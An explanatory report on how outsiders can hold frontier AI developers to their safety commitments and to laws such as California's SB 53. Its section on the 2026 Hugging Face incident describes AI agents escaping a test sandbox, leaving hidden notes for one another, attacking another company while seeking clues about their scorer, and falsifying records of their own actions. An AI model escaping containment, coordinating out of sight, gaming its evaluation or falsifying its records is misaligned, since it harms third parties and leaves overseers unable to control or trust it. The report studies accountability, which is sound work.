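# How outsiders can enforce AI developers' safety commitments and regulations

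## What AI developers have promised and who outside can hold them to it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. Only a handful exist, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For several years, most of the rules on how they should handle severe risks were ones they had written or agreed to themselves, but governments have since begun to add laws. What outsiders can do when they think a developer has behaved badly therefore depends a good deal on whether it has broken a promise or a legal duty.

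### Promises, safety frameworks and laws

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law required the developer to make. The best-known American set dates from July 2023, when several companies made eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what major new models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

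However, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, and the detailed red-teaming regime applied to major public releases. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues, and the administration called them a first step towards binding obligations.

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies' public record against a rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The scores reflect only what outsiders could see, so a low score may mean that a company broke its promises or just that it publishes little. The paper also found that the commitments were often too vague to show what would count as keeping them, and that nobody had set up a way to monitor the companies or report their progress to the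 public.

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed originally, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more joined later. The original signatories went further than the White House group had. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they said they would not develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. But they would be accountable for this mainly to themselves, since the accountability section, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, commits each signatory to setting up "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and assigning people and money to them.

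The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. In these documents, each developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. A framework can be much more specific than a summit pledge, with tests to run and capability thresholds to watch for, but the company can change it. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, some outside observers thought the changes weakened several commitments. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that no external body could object, demand a justification or impose any consequence.

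A developer cannot exempt itself from a legal duty. A few statutes deal with frontier AI directly, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. According to Rost, SB 53 created the first mandatory incident reporting for frontier models, though it gives nobody the power to stop a deployment. Older laws that never mention AI, such as those against deceptive business practices, also apply to AI companies. They can give a voluntary promise some legal force, because a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may be deceiving its customers, even if no law required the safeguard.

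### What enforcement needs

To hold a company to a safety commitment or regulation, outsiders need a clearly defined duty, evidence that the company breached it, someone entitled to act on the breach, and a remedy that changes what the company does.

The first of these can vary widely within a single document, as the White House promises show. The companies committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to imagine what would prove that a company had broken that promise. They also committed to publish a report for every significant new model release within scope, and anyone can notice when a report is missing.

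Outsiders have difficulty getting evidence that a developer has broken a commitment, since most of it is on the developer's own computers. To sue, they also need standing, the right to bring a particular claim, which usually belongs to someone whom the conduct has harmed in a way the law recognises. A researcher who is merely alarmed by a company's testing practices does not normally have it. A court or regulator may be able to order a fine, damages or an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it), but a fine that is small relative to the company's revenue may not change its conduct.

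Rost uses a similar test, taken from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. Outsiders must be able to observe the conduct, and a competent body must be able to make the company justify it and to impose consequences. American regulation of medical devices passes because manufacturers submit evidence before sale, a public database collects reports of harm, and the Food and Drug Administration can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. AI developers' voluntary commitments and safety frameworks fail all three parts. Rost presents the ratings as one analyst's judgement, and some of the middling ones could well go the other way, but this one requires little judgement because nobody outside the companies had the job of hearing complaints.

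### Who can act from outside

A lever here is a way for someone outside a company to change what it does. *15 Levers to Influence Frontier AI Companies* (Wehner, 2025) gives a useful overview of such levers, but Wehner spent one day on it, did not analyse how effective each lever is, and warned that the part on governance probably has important gaps. The table leaves out entries that belong to rival developers or to people who are not outsiders in the ordinary sense, such as employees, and splits up some of the rest.

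| Outside actor | What they can do | Closest entry in Wehner's list |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Pass laws, investigate, sue, set terms for public contracts | Regulate them; buy from them |
| Courts | Order payment or a change of conduct, once someone brings a case | Sue them |
| Claimants | Bring that case, if they have standing | Sue them |
| Standards bodies | Write norms that laws and contracts may later adopt | Set standards for them |
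| Customers | Demand safety terms or go elsewhere | Buy from them |
| Suppliers | Attach conditions to chips, computing power or data | Sell to them |
| Investors | Attach conditions to money, or take board seats | Invest in them |
| Insurers | Raise the price of cover, or refuse it | Insure them |
| Independent assessors | Test models and examine incidents, usually by invitation | Collaborate with them |
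| Advisers | Bring evidence and arguments to people who make decisions | Convince them |
| Campaigners | Make recklessness embarrassing and caution respectable | Set social expectations for them |

Very few of these actors can compel a developer to do anything. Courts can, and so can public enforcers, the government bodies with power to investigate or sue. A counterparty, meaning anyone who deals with the developer by contract, can refuse to deal, but how much pressure this creates depends on how much the developer needs the deal. Wehner gives the chip companies Nvidia and TSMC as a strong case, because developers have no real substitute for their products. Wehner also notes that consumer boycotts have been used much less in AI safety than in the animal rights or environmental movements. Assessors, advisers and campaigners have to persuade, or supply facts to someone with more power.

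### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, running commands and using tools. This was a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer fails to stop it in time.

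The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. In each task, the agent is supposed to use a particular vulnerability to reach a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. It relied on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection, to contain them. However, the agents could access one shared internal service, Artifactory, which supplied software packages.

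According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory in May, two months before the attack, and by 26 May some had used the service to get onto the internet. An internal team saw signs of both at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' traffic then caused an Artifactory outage, and on 5 July responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, closed the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The company writes that the leaders handling the incident did not yet appreciate that the agents had built a message board.

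By 8 July they had built another one and found another way out to the internet. On 10 July an agent posted 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials that it had found publicly exposed. The next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold in one place to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines, and they also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face estimated in its technical timeline that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, ending on 13 July, and it recovered about 17,600 of their actions.

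Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its monitoring system, which partly relied on AI, flagged the intrusion, and its staff removed the attacker and told law enforcement. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous agents, but the company could not identify the model behind them. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

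Two days later OpenAI's monitoring detected odd activity on its internal systems, where agents were gaining administrator access to a research cluster. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, the programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible. This was about eight weeks after the internal team's sighting in May. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

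On 26 August OpenAI published its full 37-page report. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published their own 91-page analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). That analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

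The two organisations' work also changed the account of why the attack happened. OpenAI first said that the models broke in to get test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the flags by cheating, and that many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents were mainly looking for clues to how the automated scorer worked, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would check how they got the flag. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's in-house scorer never made that check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

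The investigators took no payment, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, far more access than outsiders usually get. But OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information. The agreed questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended or how good the company's own investigation was. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to go through the material, and they admit they might not have noticed if it had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, apparently as small experiments.

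The attack is well established, because the victim, the developer and an outside team broadly agree about it. But the account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May, June and early July comes only from OpenAI. The company concedes that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

It is less clear which duty, if any, OpenAI broke. None of the eight White House promises covers containing a model during internal tests. The Seoul promise not to develop systems with unmitigated risks comes closer, but each signatory judges its own mitigations. The incident also exposed a gap in the laws on reporting. California has since sued OpenAI under general state law. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it ran such tests and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.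 OpenAI has said publicly that it ran the tests in an isolated environment, that the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and that its own monitoring raised the alert that led it to discover the attack.

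## Showing that a developer has broken a commitment

Most outsiders cannot subpoena a developer, as California's Attorney General did with OpenAI before suing it, so they have only what the company chooses to publish. To show a breach, they usually compare the company's published promise with its later accounts of what it did. This is slow, but a small organisation can do it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, keeps a public tracker of changes to AI companies' safety policies and of what it considers violations of them.

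### Checking a commitment clause by clause

The checker starts by saving the text of the commitment, because a company can change a web page at any time and the version that matters is the one in force when the company acted. A good copy has a date and a hash, a string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives company policies, keeps copies like this. In early September 2026 it noticed that OpenAI had reorganised the web page for one of its safety frameworks, removing a link to its article on the Hugging Face incident and adding one to the safety overview of a new model. A person also needs to open the copy and read it, because automatic copying can fail. In October ConductAtlas withdrew its latest capture of the same framework because it had saved something other than the document.

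The next step is to find a clause that states who must do what, and when. Deadlines are the easiest to check. The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until a summit in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. The Midas Project (2025) reported that month that most of them, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept this promise.

Numerical thresholds also help show a breach, though a company can still dispute what they apply to. xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI justified the release by saying the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project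 and so is a party to several of these disputes.

Before looking at what the company did, the checker should list what would count as keeping the promise, including the readings that favour the company. Otherwise the checker may be tempted to settle on the strictest reading after seeing that the company fails it. A dispute in February 2026 was about what OpenAI had to do to keep a promise. OpenAI had published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and protections, with its new coding model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* described the model as the first the company was treating as "High capability" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, and stated that this activated "the associated safeguards". The Midas Project alleged that the framework also required safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or hides what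 it can do, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Fortune reported at the time that OpenAI also called its own wording "ambiguous". Two writers on AI safety, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the clause and concluded that it was unambiguous. Gallagher adds that OpenAI says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. If so, the company excused itself on the basis of something it could not measure well, which seems to me a bigger problem than the clause's wording.

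No outside body had the authority to settle the argument before the model shipped. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, Fortune reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for models it used internally on a large scale.

The comparison has to cover everything the company published about the release, including change logs and blog posts as well as the system card, since a missing item may be somewhere else. The checker should then ask the company for its answer, which is fair and can also produce evidence. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked where they were,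 a spokesperson first answered that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Even if that inference is wrong, Google had claimed in its second answer to have evaluations it had not published.

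The checker's published report should include the saved text, the comparison and the company's reply, and should claim no more than the documents support. If an evaluation is missing from every public document, the checker can conclude only that the company did not publish it. An outsider would normally need a whistleblower or an auditor with inside access to show that the company never ran it.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

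In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had promised to sort each new model into risk tiers in four categories, but then released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

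The promise is in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, but it says the newer document is the one that meets its obligations under SB 53, so that is the right text to check. The four categories are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

The promise in OpenAI's framework is spread over several sentences. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm in three of the four categories, all except harmful manipulation. It estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It documents the results in a model report. When it launches a model, it publishes "details of these assessments" in the system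 card or elsewhere.

Read strictly, this promise requires OpenAI to publish a tier in each category for each model. Under a looser reading, OpenAI can keep the tiers private as long as it publishes some details of the assessment behind them. The looser reading fits the text better, because OpenAI never wrote that it would publish the tiers.

Nolan and Forlini report that the system cards mention no tiers and have no sections for the four categories. But OpenAI published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, so the allegation is stronger in some categories than in others.

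| Category | What OpenAI wrote in the framework | What it published with the models | Strength of the allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three tiers; it estimates this risk now | No tier, but a "critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework | Moderate: OpenAI can argue that the rating supplies the details |
| CBRN | Three tiers; it estimates this risk now | No tier; the Preparedness Framework also covers biology | Moderate, for the same reason |
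| Harmful manipulation | No tiers defined; its approach is "exploratory" | No tier | Weak: there was no tier to assign |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, most of them open to substantial change; it estimates this risk now | No tier, and no matching category in the Preparedness Framework, according to the Midas Project | Strong |

OpenAI did publish some evidence relevant to loss of control. Its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. But this only compares the model with an earlier one. The tiers depend on what a model is able to do, so a model could behave better than its predecessor and still belong in a higher tier. A model reaches the second tier, for example, if it is about as capable as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can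 reliably evade detection, including by people or systems that monitor its written reasoning.

OpenAI told the reporters that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53 and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements. It had said much the same when it published the newer document. The reply helps with cyber offence, for which the Preparedness Framework has a rating, but it does not explain where a reader can find the loss-of-control assessment.

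The public documents are therefore good evidence that OpenAI left out the tiers, and reasonable evidence that it failed to publish the loss-of-control details it had promised. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke the law, because it may have assigned tiers in model reports that outsiders have not seen. A public enforcer could ask for those reports.

In November the California Attorney General sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other loss-of-control incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Its caption cites a nuisance statute and the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It does not cite SB 53. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI responded that it is working to address misaligned activity by its models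 and that the case targets a problem facing "every major AI lab".

### Scoring many companies at once

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* applied similar checks to 16 companies. The researchers divided the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The promise on societal risks, for instance, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers then looked for evidence on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

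The average score was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

That last result is weak evidence of poor security. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect. The evidence is almost two years old and predates every model discussed in this section. The researchers also made recommendations, which are less dated. They want each commitment to specify what evidence would show that a company had kept it, and they suggest that companies report on their progress, perhaps six months after signing.

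*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies had promised in the first place. It scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall came from companies not adopting practices that others in the group already had.

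These scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good it is or whether the company follows it. They also involve judgement, and a company could reasonably object to being scored against nuclear power when its own field is so new. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. Their December 2025 evaluation predates the 2026 changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Its close reading of the documents' wording is its most useful part, because it helps explain why breaches are so difficult to prove.

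### Why some commitments are almost impossible to break

Most of the 12 companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. A company that has promised to consider a pause can keep that promise by considering one briefly and then continuing development. Similarly, under OpenAI's newer framework, the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so it would comply even if it consulted nobody.

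Outsiders cannot yet check other commitments because companies have not said what safeguards they will use. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tended to commit to developing safeguards rather than specify them in advance, particularly for loss of control, where they mostly described open research problems. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

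Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, because holding back a model may prevent little harm if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. But each company can then point to the least careful of the others, and standards can fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. An outsider trying to prove a breach would also need evidence about the rivals' models.

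There is a case for some of this flexibility, because developers do not know which abilities their next models will have and a precise test can become useless within months. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's lack of prescription as arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists several choices California faces in implementing the law, including how detailed frameworks should be. Anyone trying to show a breach will be able to do so less often if the state accepts less detail.

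A company can rewrite even a precise commitment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to consist of if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would put certain safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. If an outsider now showed that Anthropic had continued development without meeting them, that would no longer be evidence of a broken commitment to pause.

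Gallagher reports two reasons that people at Anthropic gave. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

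Karnofsky's reason is a serious one. The old policy relied on Anthropic to measure its own models honestly, but penalized it heavily for one of the possible results. Removing the penalty may well make the measurements more candid, but it also removes the consequence they were supposed to trigger. Kaplan's reason is close to what critics had predicted. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher, too, thinks the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone, and concludes that outsiders should set minimum standards for every developer.

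A developer that revises a commitment has not necessarily weakened it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after the model Astra neared the critical threshold for cyber capability. The timing invites suspicion, but OpenAI was also adding monitoring that required about 20% more computing power. To tell a sensible update from a weaker promise, outsiders need the old text, the new text and the company's reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without a clear justification. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, which at least gives outsiders a deadline they can check.

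Companies can also keep their more demanding promises out of the document that the law enforces. Shortly before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher writes that this framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed commitments stayed in Anthropic's voluntary policy. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with the framework, because it was designed to be easy to satisfy.

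## Using the laws written for frontier developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws aimed at developers of the most capable models. California's took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's since 2 August. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. Under the two laws already in force, only a public authority can penalise a developer, so an outsider who finds a breach has to persuade that authority to act.

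### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets a company's duties according to the computing used to train its models and its revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, and only they can face the civil penalty. A well-funded start-up that crosses the computing threshold but has little revenue must still publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about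 catastrophic risk, but the state cannot fine it under SB 53 for failing to do so.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that gives one person dangerous medical advice.

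A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

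Because of the duty to comply, a developer that breaks the promises in its framework now also breaks the law. But the state does not decide what goes into the framework. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

Large developers have other duties that outsiders can check more easily. When one releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card can contain all of this, so a checker can compare the card with both the statute's list and the framework. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, although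 it has a defence if a statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public does not see these summaries.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It covers missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the framework. The law does not explain how to count violations. If a court treated each of the three model releases in the Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million. The penalty section also does not let a court order the developer to change anything. However, SB 53 leaves other laws intact, including those California used to sue OpenAI in November.

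Ordinary members of the public have one formal route under SB 53: reporting a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, and few outsiders will know all of that. The office must review reports from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the office will publish an anonymised annual summary from January 2027.

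Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, is more favourable, and describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. The law makes developers hand over documents but gives the state no new power to inspect a company or test a model, which supports the critics on this point. In August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco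 news outlet.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", although it seems like the kind of event the legislature meant to cover.

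The explanation is in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or steals or alters them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

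Nobody died or was hurt in the attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could make it reportable. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions, but it was not yet public whether the agents had tried to hide this. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because the benchmark was meant to bring out hacking skill on set tasks, not an attack on a real company. The hardest part of the clause was the increase in catastrophic risk. They thought an incident with no injuries and little financial loss was far from the mass harm in the statute, and that most improvements in AI models could be said to raise the risk a little.

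Arnold and Llerena wrote this in July, and Snow spoke on 10 August. The reports from OpenAI and from METR and Redwood Research came out on 26 August, and their accounts of hidden messages and falsified records considerably strengthen the case for deception. The case for catastrophic risk is also stronger than Arnold and Llerena allow, since the statute's definition mentions both autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade control, and the agents had done both. The state's reading is still defensible, but others are possible, and the office reached its reading before the best evidence was public. It later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company.

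The state would have learned very little from a report under SB 53 in any case. OpenAI connected itself to the attack on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to file a report with the incident's date, a brief description and the reasons it qualified. OpenAI voluntarily published more than that on 21 July. The state would also have kept the report confidential.

Mission Local adds that the law did not cover similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and has an interest in the comparison, but audits could have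 shown how a company behaves before an incident, which incident reports cannot do. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047. Since the attack they have asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report a loss of control or the theft of a model even if it causes no harm. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate and adjust the rules as they learn which incidents matter. They object to the current definition mainly because officials often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident points to greater danger, until they have the information a report is meant to supply.

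In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter warns that badly designed rules could discourage companies from reporting incidents voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena partly accept this, and suggest short initial notices, confidentiality and longer deadlines for incidents that are not emergencies.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) follow California's law closely. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026), Phillips-Robins and Singer call the differences between New York's and California's laws "minor but meaningful". According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to fit all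 three states' laws. An outsider can therefore check the same document against each law.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | Amended version, 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Large developers covered | Model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same, except for universities doing academic research and a state research consortium | Same as California |
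| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish | Publish, and submit to audit |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Reportable incidents | The four situations above | Same definition | Same definition |

New York's main addition is a supervisor, the state's Department of Financial Services, which will oversee large developers, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, far less than California's 15 days, and that the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. But the shorter deadline would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, because New York's definition of a reportable incident would have left it out for the same reasons as California's.

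From 2028, Illinois will require an independent auditor to check each year whether a large developer is following its own framework, which no other state requires. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but that it was dropped from the RAISE Act during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. An audit would settle some disputes that outsiders cannot, such as whether OpenAI assigned risk tiers in documents it did not publish. However, auditors will judge a company against standards it wrote itself, so a vague framework will make the audit easy to pass. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that whistleblower protections and a duty to make disclosures to the state begin a year before the audits.

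### Bills in Congress

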